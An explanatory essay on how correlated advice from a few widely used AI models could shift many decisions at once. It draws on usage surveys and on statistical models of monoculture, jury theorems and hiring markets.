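# Correlated advice when many decision-makers consult the same few AI models

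## What correlated advice is and who could be affected

Correlated advice is advice that many people receive separately but that tends to be right or wrong together, because it comes from the same or similar sources. Newspapers, textbooks and consultants can supply it. The subject has drawn new attention since officials, managers and professionals began consulting a small number of AI systems.

Suppose a hundred city treasurers who have never met face the same decision in the same week. Interest rates have just moved, tax receipts are slightly below forecast, and each treasurer has to tell a council whether to borrow now for road repairs or wait a year. Each describes the city's finances to the same chatbot and asks for advice. Suppose also that the chatbot has a slight, unintended bias towards waiting. Each treasurer gets a sensible-looking answer fitted to the city's own numbers, without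 knowing that the other ninety-nine are getting similar advice. If enough of them follow it, road work drops in dozens of cities at once. An economist looking at the results would probably assume that the treasurers had decided independently.

The chatbot in this story runs on a large language model (from here on, a model), which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language. To write an answer, it repeatedly computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The same question can therefore bring different answers. The probabilities come from training and stay the same until the company changes the model. If the model would advise waiting in 70 runs out of 100, any one treasurer may get either answer, but the model would tell about 70 of the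 hundred treasurers to wait.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draw affects the answer. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely continuation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, set it to 0.1 to get almost fixed answers when asking three models for forecasts. Most people who use an ordinary chatbot never change the setting, and the answers they get also vary with how they word the question and what documents they attach. Some of that variation is warranted because the cities differ.

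There are two kinds of tilt. A shared error is the part of the advice's error that is the same for everyone who asks. It can occur only when a question has a right answer, such as what next year's tax receipts will be. A shared leaning is a consistent preference, found across models, for one kind of answer to questions that may have no single correct answer, such as how much debt a careful city should carry. Correlation alone is not a fault. If a hundred treasurers all receive the correct forecast, their advice is correlated and they benefit from it.

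### From crops to job applicants

The worry has an older name, monoculture, which comes from farming. A region that plants a single high-yielding variety does well in ordinary years but can lose the whole harvest to one pathogen. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) trace the comparison from farming to computer security, where it became common, and then to lending. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale had applied it to credit assessment, arguing that lenders' methods had converged and then failed together when the economy changed.

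Kleinberg and Raghavan use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their running example, two firms can each buy the same ranking of job applicants from one vendor. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the two firms can end up with worse hires even when the shared ranking is more accurate than either firm's own, and without any outside shock. The opposite is polyculture, in which decision-makers use different algorithms or their own judgment. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg extended the analysis to markets with many firms and remarked that the concern may be especially important if many decision-makers use the same language models.

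Advice differs from the crop and the ranking because people can reject it. A blight kills the plants it reaches, and a ranking determines who gets hired when a firm hires from the top of the list. A treasurer who consults a chatbot may think the answer is wrong, and still has to persuade a council. Results about screening software therefore apply to advice only to the extent that people do what the chatbot suggests.

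### The claim as a chain

Stated fully, the claim that correlated advice from models could shift many decisions at once needs four things to be true:

1. Many decision-makers ask few models.
2. Those models share errors or leanings.
3. People absorb the errors or leanings into their own decisions.
4. The resulting decisions add up to something that matters.

Correlated advice matters only if decision-makers consult the same few sources, act on the advice, and make decisions that have significant effects. If treasurers spread their questions over twenty dissimilar sources, their mistakes will be scattered and will largely cancel out. If they read the answer and then do what they had already planned, the advice will change nothing. And if the only effect is that some roads are repaired in May instead of April, few people would be much affected.

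Researchers can test the first three conditions separately. They can count who uses which model. They can put the same questions to several models and compute the error correlation, which measures how far two sources err on the same questions and in the same direction. They can also run experiments in which people answer a question, see advice and answer again. These experiments measure the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. Whether the decisions add up is harder to test in isolation because it depends on the setting. A hundred cities that all postpone borrowing may move the price of municipal bonds, whereas when a hundred doctors prescribe the same second-best drug, each prescription harms one patient without changing the effect of the others.

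Spiro uses a similar list, with three conditions: models have systematic biases, the biases are correlated across models so that switching provider does not help, and human decision-makers absorb them. Spiro assumes that a few models are widely used, which also deserves checking. The more alike the models are, the less concentrated their use has to be for the claim to hold. Similarity between models doesn't matter if every doctor in a country uses the same tool, but whether advice is correlated depends almost entirely on it when county employees divide themselves among five chatbots.

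### Who asks a model what to decide

Surveys suggest that AI use is common in government work. In a poll of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, more than 70% said they use AI. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, released the poll with sponsorship from Google. In the United States, 82% of state chief information officers say their employees use generative AI in daily work, up from 53% in 2024, Smart Cities Dive reports. This figure counts officers who know of some use, so the share of employees who use it could be much lower. The respondents most like the invented treasurers are 299 employees of 29 New York counties, 63% of whom use at least one generative AI tool. They answered the *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026), which the state's association of counties (NYSAC) ran and, according to its compiler, wrote up with help from generative AI.

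Evidence on AI use in finance offices is mixed. In a Stanford survey cited in Boulder County's (2025) slides on AI in government finance, one public employee in four used AI for work, and use was higher among finance and administrative staff than among others. Government finance chiefs surveyed by AGA (2025), an association of government accountants, reported little normal use in their workplaces, although federal auditors had just counted over 1,100 AI use cases at eleven agencies. For private firms, the Boulder slides report that 78% of organisations use AI. That figure includes a company whether its chief executive asks a chatbot about an acquisition or its help desk uses one to sort complaints, so it is very weak evidence of how executives make decisions.

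Most of this use is not a request for a decision. The finance staff in the Stanford survey used AI for routine analysis, memos and summaries. In New Zealand's survey of its government agencies, on Digital.govt.nz, agencies reported using AI most often in administration and technology, followed by communications and policy. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a set of guidelines for policymaking, sorts what models can do for policymakers into collection, interpretation, synthesis and drafting, and does not include deciding. A model's leaning could still affect the work at any of these four stages. For example, an official who reads a model's summary of four hundred consultation responses forms a view from the points the model kept.

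Three American surveys from 2026 allow a comparison between using AI at all and using it for something close to a judgment. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports the consultancy Penta Group's survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 112 of 502 randomly sampled federal judges. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,692 physicians.

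| Group | Any use | Use closest to a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Federal policymakers and senior staff (Axios) | 60% use AI at least once a day | 27% say AI informs their perspective on a topic |
| Federal judges (Jaitley and colleagues) | 62% have used a listed AI tool in judicial work | 4.5% use AI to "inform decisions", 1.8% to "make decisions" |
| Physicians (American Medical Association) | 72% have at least one AI use in their practice | 17% use it for assistive diagnosis |

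The drop from the middle column to the right-hand one is steep, and for judges it is close to total: on a question that 110 of them answered, 4.5% is five people and 1.8% is two. But the right-hand column probably understates how much advice people take. Thirty percent of the judges use AI for legal research. One of them described turning to it with broad, open-ended questions "to help steer me towards appropriate authority or precedent." A judge whom a tool steers to one line of precedent and away from another has received advice on the outcome, whichever box the judge ticks. The physicians' figures have the same blurred edge. Only 17% report assistive diagnosis, while 39% use AI for summaries of research and standards of care, and a summary of the standard of care comes very near to an answer about what to do for the patient. (The medical association's headline figure of 81% is softer than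 it looks. It includes 9% who are unsure which AI uses their practice offers.)

The policymakers' figure is the most important to track because it rose from 17% to 27% in a year. It is also the vaguest, since "informs" could cover anything from checking a date to adopting a position. The most common tasks in the same survey were background research, at 42%, and writing and editing, at 40%.

Medicine is the clearest case of a profession whose members ask a model what to do in very large numbers, because researchers have analyzed the questions themselves, which are better evidence than a survey. OpenEvidence is a free AI service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published an analysis in *JAMA* of about 270 million queries that some 950,000 American clinicians had sent it over two and a half years. According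 to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and management, with diagnosis at 13.9%. A language model classified the queries, so these percentages are reliable only as rough figures. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog post about the study, adds that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. Doctors are least likely to notice a wrong answer to those questions.

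### How few models they ask

Medicine is also where use is most concentrated. Monthly users of OpenEvidence rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The company claimed in January 2026 that more than 40% of American physicians use it on an average day. Another company announcement describes a randomised study in which one group of physicians could choose any tool while working through clinical cases. They used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses, more than all other outside AI tools combined (19.8%), so they used no outside AI tool in more than half of their responses.

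It is uncertain whether one service will keep this position. The Miami Herald lists the competitors: UpToDate, an established reference work that now has a chatbot interface; the physicians' network Doximity; the note-taking company Abridge; and OpenAI, with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. OpenEvidence has responded by offering hospitals free systemwide deployment connected to their electronic health records (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). A tool inside the patient's record is easier to consult than one in another window, so the offer could concentrate use further.

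Judges spread their use more widely across tools. Of the respondents, 38.4% had used the AI tools of the research service Westlaw, and 28.6% had used ChatGPT. About 15% had used Microsoft's Copilot, about the same share had used Google's Gemini, and one judge had used Anthropic's Claude. In the New York counties, 79% of those who use any generative tool use ChatGPT, but about half of the users work with more than one tool. NYSAC recommends that counties evaluate and settle on approved platforms, which is sensible for protecting confidential data but would also narrow the range of advice within each county.

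Government purchasing steers agencies towards the same few AI products. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US agencies can use. In August 2025, it announced a deal offering ChatGPT Enterprise to every participating federal agency for one dollar for a year (GSA, 2025). Around the same time, FedScoop reported, GSA added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to a purchasing schedule that is also open to state and local governments. By the summer of 2026, millions of federal employees had been using these three products under such agreements, according to a later FedScoop article. The one-year offers were then about to lapse, and new terms have followed. According to GSA, a September 2026 agreement with OpenAI takes 50% off the price of ChatGPT usage, with no minimum order. Claude is discounted by 40% until January 2029, and GSA lists state, local, territorial and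 tribal governments among the eligible buyers. Agencies can choose from several vendors and are not required to pick only one.

The number of brands in use can overstate or understate the number of models being consulted. Many products run on another company's model, as Copilot initially did on OpenAI's, so two employees using different products may be consulting the same model. A single product may also send different questions to different models. None of the surveys included a question about the underlying model. Agreement can also come from the material a tool searches. OpenEvidence licenses articles from leading journals, so some of the agreement among its answers would have existed anyway among doctors who read those journals.

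### What the counts leave out

The surveys have ordinary weaknesses. Fewer than a quarter of the sampled judges replied, and Jaitley and colleagues warn that interest in AI, or embarrassment about using it, may have affected who answered and how. Fifteen judges named an AI tool they use in their work and then said they do not use AI in their work.

Often, someone other than the decision-maker consults the AI. The judges estimated that others in their chambers, mostly law clerks, use AI for legal research more than they do (39.8% against 30%). One judge uses no AI tools but has a spouse who uses them and passes on the findings. AI advice can influence a decision through a clerk's memo or an aide's briefing without the decision-maker ever opening a chatbot, and surveys of decision-makers will miss this. This is partly why outsiders struggle to establish whether a chatbot influenced a particular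 decision, as they did in the argument over the 2025 US tariff formula.

Counts of users also don't show whether people ask the same questions. Seven hundred thousand clinicians use one service, but an error about a rare drug affects only those who ask about that drug. The treasurers' case is dangerous because they all ask about borrowing in the same week. Adoption figures lack a baseline too. Before chatbots, many of these people consulted the same few reference works or the same first page of search results. To the extent that AI has replaced those shared sources, concentration has risen less than AI use. Finally, the *JAMA* study describes use, not outcomes, as Nonalgorithmic notes. It doesn't show whether the answers were right or whether any doctor changed a treatment because of them.

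On this evidence, the first condition holds well for American medicine. It holds partly for government, where AI use is widespread and there are few vendors, but most tasks stop short of making a decision. It holds only weakly for judges so far.

### Influence and power

Correlated advice raises two separate concerns, influence and power. A model has influence if its answers change decisions. A person or organisation has power over those decisions only if they can deliberately alter the answers and roughly foresee what readers will do. In the treasurers' case, the model has influence, but so far nobody has power over the decisions. Nobody planned the tilt in the chatbot's answers or profits from it, and the company that trained the chatbot may not know about it.

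Widespread reliance does make power easier to acquire, and several parties are in a position to try. Drug and medical-device companies pay for OpenEvidence through advertising, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). This gives advertisers a reason to want favourable answers, but it is not evidence that any answer has changed. Buyers can also apply pressure. When GSA added the three companies' products to its schedule, its officials tied the contract to the Trump administration's campaign against "ideological bias" in models, according to FedScoop. The government was using its purchasing terms to shape the leanings of a system its own staff would consult, although a contract clause does not guarantee that a model's answers will change, or change in the direction the buyer wanted.

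The company that runs the model can change its advice most directly, by retraining the model or rewriting its standing instructions, and every user gets the new version. If the company learned that its chatbot was nudging cities to put off road repairs, it could correct the advice to all hundred treasurers in an afternoon. It could also introduce a bias in the same way, and because each treasurer sees only one answer, they would have trouble telling a correction from a new bias.

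## How one shared error changes many decisions

A small model shows how using the same chatbot can make each treasurer more accurate but the hundred of them less accurate as a group. Suppose they all have to estimate next year's state grant for road repairs. Each starts with a private estimate that has its own error. One treasurer is $12 million too high, for example, and another is $7 million too low. These errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10 million, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within $10 million of the truth.

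Each treasurer then asks the chatbot. For simplicity, they all get the same answer, which differs from the truth by the shared error, b. Over many questions, b averages zero with a standard deviation of 5, so the chatbot's typical error is half a treasurer's.

Finally, each treasurer gives the advice a weight, w, of 0.5. If a treasurer's own figure is 120 and the advice is 100, the treasurer reports 110.

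### One treasurer and the average of a hundred

If e is a treasurer's private error, the error of the final estimate is

(1 − w)e + wb

Since e and b are unrelated, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The private part contributes 0.25 × 100 = 25 and the shared part 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, for a total of 31.25. Taking the square root shows that listening to the chatbot has cut a typical treasurer's error from 10 to about 5.6.

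Now let the treasurers' association average the hundred estimates. Averaging divides the variance of the private part by N, the number of people, because errors above and below the truth cancel. It does nothing to the shared part, which is the same in every estimate. The variance of the group's error is therefore

(1 − w)² × 100/N + w² × 25

which is 0.25 + 6.25 = 6.5 for a hundred people. The group's error is about 2.5. Without the chatbot it would have been 10 divided by the square root of 100, which is 1. More treasurers wouldn't help: with a million of them the private part disappears and the error is still 2.5.

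An error of 2.5 can change many yes-or-no decisions, even when private errors are as large as 10. Suppose each treasurer starts repairs only if the grant looks likely to exceed 100 million, and the true amount is exactly 100 million. Without advice, about 50 go ahead, give or take five. If the chatbot is 5 too high, the final estimates centre on 102.5 with a scatter of only 5, and about 69 go ahead. If it is 5 too low, about 31 do. A shared leaning also moves the group's average by w times its size.

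### What a hundred opinions are worth

The correlation between two treasurers' final errors, r, is the shared part of the variance divided by the whole: 6.25/31.25, or 0.2. That looks low. To see what it does, compare the hundred with a smaller group of fully independent people who are individually just as accurate. The average of N correlated estimates has the variance of one estimate multiplied by (1 + (N − 1)r)/N, while the average of M independent estimates has that variance divided by M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgments:

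M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For N = 100 and r = 0.2, M is 4.8. As N grows, M approaches 1/r, which is 5 here, so treasurers with this correlation can never be worth more than five independent ones, however many there are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish and uses it to estimate that nine language models voting on the same questions were worth about two independent votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

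The 4.8 judgments are advised judgments, each with an error of 5.6. The hundred advised treasurers are worth about 15 unaided ones, whose errors are 10. The effective number also depends on what the judgments are for, so it doesn't mean much unless that purpose is stated. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, computed the effective size of one panel of 32 models in several ways. The panel was worth about two votes when they counted only right and wrong answers. It was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people, depending on the task, when they measured how closely it reproduced the spread of human opinion. A measure of the variety in its errors gave 4.2 to 6.5.

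The weight on advice matters more than any other quantity in the example, as the same arithmetic shows for other values of w:

| Weight on advice (w) | Error of one treasurer | Error of the group average | Correlation (r) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |

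A treasurer's own estimate is most accurate with a weight of 0.8 on the chatbot's answer, but the group average is most accurate with a weight of about 0.04. Each treasurer is therefore sensible to follow the chatbot closely, even though the association would prefer that nearly everyone ignored it. The same conflict arises when firms choose which algorithm to use.

### Three chatbots instead of one

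Suppose the treasurers divide evenly among three chatbots, each with a shared error of 5. If the chatbots' errors are independent, they partly cancel and the group's error falls from 2.5 to about 1.5. If the errors correlate at 0.8, it falls only to about 2.4. The 0.8 is an assumption, but it is close to the average of 0.77 that Spiro measured between three companies' models. By the formula for M, three chatbots whose errors correlate at 0.8 are equivalent to 1.15 independent chatbots. Competition between providers therefore protects the group only to the extent that their chatbots make different errors.

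### The unaided crowd was never fully independent

So far the example has favoured the unaided crowd by assuming that people's errors are independent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object to that assumption in the theory of shared algorithms. People share a culture and biases, and their information overlaps. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors.

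Even the lowest correlation in that range reverses the result. If the treasurers' private errors correlate at 0.1, the error of the unaided average is 3.3, and taking the chatbot's advice lowers it to 3.0. At 0.3, the advice lowers it from 5.5 to 3.7. The treasurers' shared error does more harm than the chatbot's, and moving halfway towards a different source dilutes it.

This benefit can disappear if the chatbot makes the same mistakes as the crowd. Some overlap is likely because models learn from text that people wrote. With a private correlation of 0.1, the advice stops improving the average once the chatbot's error correlates with the crowd's shared error at more than about 0.24. With a private correlation of 0.3, the advice helps even if the two errors coincide completely. Whether shared advice harms a group's pooled estimate therefore depends on how independent the group's members were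 beforehand, which critics of monoculture rarely measure.

### Pooled decisions

An error in the average matters only if something depends on the average, as when an organisation combines forecasts, traders' bids set a price, or a committee votes. Pooling judgments in these cases cancels private errors but leaves the shared error in place.

The treasurers' private knowledge is still in their answers, but the average gives it too little weight. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* explains that when judges use shared information, a simple average overemphasises it at the expense of what each one knows privately. If the association knew the chatbot's answer and how much weight the treasurers gave it, it could subtract the chatbot's contribution and bring the error back to 1, but it normally knows neither. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*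 proposes asking each person for an estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. People's guesses about others lie closer to the information they think everyone has, so using both answers helps to separate shared information from private. The method would probably work less well for the treasurers, because each one doesn't know that the other ninety-nine asked the same chatbot.

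The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns groups voting on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises toward one as the group grows. With 101 such voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

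A secret ballot does not make votes independent, because voters who never influence one another can still rely on the same evidence, such as the same witness reports or a misleading test result (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to have been misleading, and the other voters are more likely to be wrong too.

One classical model of dependence has an "opinion leader" whom each of the other voters copies with some probability. In an example with 101 voters, the leader is a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Each voter copies it with probability one-half and otherwise relies on their own judgment, which is right 60% of the time. Copying raises individual accuracy from 60% to 70% but lowers the majority's accuracy from 98% to 80%. When the chatbot is wrong, each voter has only a 30% chance of being right, so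 the majority is almost always wrong too, and adding more voters does not help. A modern version of the theorem, set out in the encyclopedia, likewise implies that the majority of a very large group is right only about as often as the shared evidence points to the right answer.

Occasional copying is much less dangerous. Aksu (2026) proved in *Odds Law* that shared causes of error keep the majority's error rate above some minimum, however large the group, only if they can push each member's chance of being right below 50%. Otherwise the majority still approaches certainty as the group grows, but more slowly. In the example, the threshold is copying the chatbot one time in six. If voters copy it one time in ten, each still has a 54% chance of being right when the chatbot is wrong. Overall, the majority of the 101 voters is then right about 96% of the time, and a larger electorate would be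 right more often.

Correlation also makes unanimity less reassuring. Five independent advisers who are each wrong 20% of the time will all be wrong on about one question in 3,000, but if all five repeat one source with that same error rate, they will all be wrong on one question in five. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that the user sees the same unanimous panel in both cases. Treating agreement among correlated advisers as independent confirmation is called correlation neglect.

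### Separate decisions

When a hundred doctors each treat one patient, each patient is affected by their own doctor's error, not the average across all the doctors. In the treasurers' example, shared advice reduced the individual error from 10 to 5.6. If harm grows with the square of the error, that reduction removes more than two-thirds of the harm.

A shared tool can reduce the expected number of errors but make the remaining ones happen together. Suppose 100 doctors each have one patient with the same disease. Without the tool, each doctor independently has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong drug. If they all follow a tool that recommends the wrong drug for 5% of diseases, the expected number of patients on the wrong drug drops from 20 to 5. But that number would nearly always be between 10 and 30 without the tool, while with it the number is 100 for 5% of diseases and zero for the rest.

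If each patient's harm is separate, this clustering is no reason to refuse the tool, because five is better than twenty. Clustering becomes a reason to refuse it when harms compound, for instance if all hundred patients need the same scarce intensive care in the same month. Clustering also makes second opinions less useful. A patient who doubts the first doctor's wrong answer will hear it again from a second doctor, who previously would have been right four times out of five.

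Clustered failures can be easier to repair. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove when the outcomes follow from one algorithm's ranking than when many algorithms interact to produce them. But the makers of the medical tool would first have to notice its mistake, and no doctor is prescribing a different drug whose results could reveal it.

### Rival decisions

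Correct advice can lose its value when rivals all follow it. Suppose ten coffee chains each plan one new shop. The best neighbourhood in town would bring in 130 customers an hour, and nine others would bring in 100 each. A chatbot correctly tells every chain which neighbourhood is best. If only one chain follows the advice, it gets 30 more customers an hour than it would elsewhere. If all ten follow it, they split the 130 customers and get 13 each, while the other nine neighbourhoods get no new shop.

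Rivals sometimes need to choose differently from one another, and current models are not very good at that. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for matching an unseen partner in one version and for not matching in another. When matching was rewarded, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When differing was rewarded, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. The models' written reasoning often correctly suggested picking something obscure, but the copies tended to pick the same obscure thing. Pairing different models or raising the temperature reduced the number of matches. The models in this experiment were players, not advisers. Their skill at matching is also useful where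 people gain by choosing alike, as when cities settle on a common format for their accounts.

When rivals lose value by acting on the same advice, other people sometimes benefit. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) studied a strategy of trading shares based on GPT-4's scores of company news. They found that its returns declined as the use of language models spread, which they regard as consistent with prices absorbing news more efficiently. If so, other investors got better prices as the traders lost their advantage, whereas the coffee chains' customers got no comparable benefit.

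Rivals also react, and some of the ten chains would move after a bad month. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) models a freight market in which language models make the shippers' choices and prices, capacity and ratings respond. On the first day, the choices are as uniform as theories that assume a fixed environment predict, but the market's rules, not the models, determine whether they stay uniform. Rivals have no such chance to adjust when the decision is a one-off, such as where to build a factory.

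### When one shared source is an improvement

In the original example, where the treasurers' own errors are independent, giving shared advice a weight of 0.5 leaves the group average no worse only if the advice's error is below about 1.7. The advice therefore has to be almost as accurate as the average of the whole crowd, not just better than the typical member. A source can meet this standard by drawing on the crowd, so a low effective number of judgments is not harmful in itself. If the chatbot's answer were the average of the hundred private estimates, its error would be 1, and every treasurer who adopted it outright would cut their error from 10 to 1. If all of them did, the final answers would be identical and the effective number of judgments would be one, but the group average would be as good as before and each separate decision would be far better.

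Hedden and Raghavan found the same pattern in simulated hiring with 1,000 candidates. An ensemble, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' separate estimates, produced the best hires. Firms using their own estimates did almost as well, and firms using an ordinary shared ranking did somewhat worse. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that the ensemble is practical, because someone would have to repeat every firm's data collection. A language model is trained on the writing of a great many people, but it doesn't have what each treasurer knows about the local budget unless the treasurer types it in.

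Shared advice also reduces arbitrary variation, whether or not the advice is accurate. Before the treasurers consult the chatbot, two of their estimates of the same number typically differ by about 14. Afterwards they differ by about 7, whatever the value of b. In many professions, this consistency is valuable apart from accuracy. Patients with the same illness should not get different treatment because they saw different doctors, nor should defendants with the same record get different sentences because they had different judges. Defenders of algorithmic decisions have long given consistency as a reason for using algorithms.

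Some differences between decisions are worth keeping. A city with an ageing bridge should borrow on different terms from a city without one, and advice that ignores the bridge removes this justified difference. Even arbitrary differences can be useful, because they generate evidence. If half the doctors in a country prescribe one drug and half another, researchers can later compare the results. Hedden and Raghavan reject most objections to monoculture, but consider the loss of this kind of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection.

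## When using the best model leaves the group worse off

The hundred treasurers lose accuracy as a group only if someone combines their estimates. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, using the same good source can leave two firms worse off even though nobody combines their estimates, because they cannot both hire the same person.

### Two firms and three candidates

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. Ana would bring in $100,000 a year more than her wages, Ben $50,000 and Carla nothing, but neither firm knows this. Each firm can ask its own hiring manager to rank the three, or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells the same one to both. A coin toss decides which firm hires first. That firm hires the top candidate on its ranking, and the other then hires whichever remaining candidate is highest on its own ranking.

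Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a manager's ranking half as likely. This is the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings and one that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. A manager therefore puts Ana first 57% of the time, Ben 29% and Carla 14%. The vendor's algorithm makes the same kinds of mistake slightly less often and puts Ana first 60% of the time.

If both firms rely on their managers, the first hire is worth $71,400 on average and the second $52,700, or $124,100 together. If both buy the algorithm's ranking, the first hire is worth $73,600 and the second $50,000, or $123,600 together. The algorithm's greater accuracy adds $2,200 to the value of the first hire, but the second hire is worth $2,700 less because a ranking that is wrong about Ana once is more likely to be wrong about her again. When the algorithm wrongly puts Ben first, it puts Ana second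 only 68% of the time, whereas a manager ranking the candidates afresh places Ana above Carla 76% of the time.

Both firms buy the algorithm's ranking anyway. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire, before anyone knows who will go first:

| | Rival uses its manager | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its manager | $62,100 | $61,400 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $63,800 | $61,800 |

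Each firm earns more by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both use it and earn $61,800 each, though they would each earn $62,100 if both relied on their managers. If only one firm went back to its manager, it would earn even less. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic, where opening a new road can slow every driver down.

They proved that, however accurate the managers are, some more accurate algorithm will produce this trap if two conditions hold:

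1. The firm that hires second does better with an independent ranking than with its rival's ranking, when the two are equally accurate.
2. The firm that hires second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because more of the good candidates are left.

The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would earn the same with the algorithm as with its own manager. By the second condition, this amount is less than the firm would earn if both firms used their managers. Both would therefore gain if both went back to their managers. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives each firm a definite reason to choose it, but both still earn less than they would if both used their managers.

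The conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold with three candidates if the errors in the candidates' scores follow a bell curve. They can fail in other models, such as Plackett–Luce, where each place in the ranking is a fresh draw from the remaining candidates. A first mistake therefore doesn't affect the next one, and sharing the ranking does no harm.

The loss is also small, about 0.5% in the example, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts Ana first between roughly 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm were slightly worse, one firm would keep its manager, and if it were better, both firms would gain from sharing it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's own example with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. In another of their examples, the loss is about 4% on a scale where hiring at random is worth zero. On that scale, the loss in the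 example above is about 2%. They point out that the loss could be hard to notice, since no hire goes visibly wrong.

### Markets with many firms

The loss can be much larger when there are many firms and they cannot choose their ranking. In Peng and Garg's model, there are more applicants than jobs, applicants have their own favourite firms, and each firm makes offers to everyone whose estimated value is above a cutoff. If the firms make separate estimates, an applicant gets a job when any of those estimates is above the cutoff. If they share one estimate, the applicant gets a job only when that estimate is above the cutoff.

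As the number of firms grows, firms that evaluate applicants separately eventually select only the best ones, even though no single firm is accurate and none exchange information. Adding firms does not make a shared estimate more accurate. Firms can therefore select better applicants by using separate estimates, even if each is much noisier than the shared one.

The result holds when very large errors are extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. With many evaluations per applicant, everyone's largest overestimate is then about the same size, so the better applicant has the higher top score. If evaluators occasionally overestimate someone wildly, top scores mostly reflect luck. Peng and Garg found in later work that hiring then approaches a random draw from all the applicants. The benefit of variety therefore depends on how often evaluators are wildly wrong as well as on how accurate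 they usually are.

Peng and Garg also tested the idea with simple statistical models trained on survey data to predict whether a person's income was above a threshold. They treated the people as applicants to five firms with 1,000 jobs each. With Texas data, the firms hired better using five different models than sharing any one of them in 47 of 50 comparisons. With California data, this happened in only 19 of 50, although using different models still beat the average shared model in 44. Peng and Garg think the noise in the California predictions may not have been the right kind.

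Applicants have reasons to like the shared estimate. A score above one firm's cutoff is above every firm's, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. Sending out more applications doesn't help, so applicants who can send many lose that advantage. Strong applicants who get a bad score lose out, because every firm sees the same score.

### When advice replaces research

In both hiring models, firms have to hire by the ranking they are using, whether or not they chose it. Shareholders who buy voting advice can ignore it, which makes them more like the treasurers. Proxy advisers are companies that advise investment funds on how to vote at shareholder meetings. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) models one adviser that sells the same recommendation to many shareholders. All the shareholders want the company to do well, and the adviser has no conflict of interest.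 Each shareholder can buy the recommendation, pay for independent research, do both or do neither, and the majority decides.

The 2016 version of *Proxy Advisory Firms* gives an example with 35 shareholders. Research gives the right answer 65% of the time and costs 1.5% of what the proposal could be worth to a shareholder. The adviser is right 75% of the time. Without the adviser, each shareholder has a 44.5% chance of doing research and otherwise votes at random, because shareholders can't abstain in the model. The majority is then right about 79% of the time.

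If the adviser charges more than 2.5%, nobody buys the recommendation. Between 1.6% and 2.5%, some shareholders buy it and some still do research. Below 1.6%, all research stops. If the recommendation is free, every shareholder follows it and the vote is right 75% of the time. The vote is then less accurate than it would be without the adviser, even though the recommendation is more accurate than any shareholder's own research. At a fee of 1.5%, only about a fifth of the shareholders buy the recommendation and the rest vote at random, so the majority is right only about 70% of the time.

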